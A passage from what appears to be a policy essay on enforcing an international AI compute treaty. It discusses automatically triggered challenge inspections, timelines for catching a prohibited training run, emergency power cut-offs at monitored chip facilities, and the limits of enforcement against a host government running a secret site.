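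A rapid challenge process would have to make those visits routine. Andersson Sundén and his colleagues point out that governments have not requested challenge inspections when the violator had a powerful protector. They propose letting unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so no government has to make an accusation first. This would be especially useful between the United States and China, because an accusation could disrupt a summit or a trade deal.

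Suppose the suspected country has five days to explain itself, inspectors then need three days to arrive, and they take another three to examine the site. If a meter detects a 29-day run on its second day, the inspectors finish on day 13, with 16 days left to stop it. But if the first evidence is an informant's report on day 20, they finish on day 31, after the run has ended. A run on 10,000 chips would take longer, so the same report on day 20 would leave more than eight months to stop it after the inspection.

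Enhanced inspection and suspended market access, Daley's examples of graduated consequences, would not stop a training run by themselves. The first step should be a temporary halt to the suspected run until the inspectors report. Koopmanschap and Barten note that operators can cut power to all the chips in a monitored facility from a single point, so a halt could take effect quickly. An innocent laboratory would lose a few days, which the treaty could add to its permitted training time or compensate with money. Refusing the halt would itself be a clear violation, and harsher penalties could follow without waiting for proof of what the chips were doing.

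The host government would still control the building and could refuse to cut the power. At a secret site like the cold store, it could also keep inspectors out until the run was over. The other side could retaliate at once by cutting off the rented computing it controlled, but that would not stop the run either.
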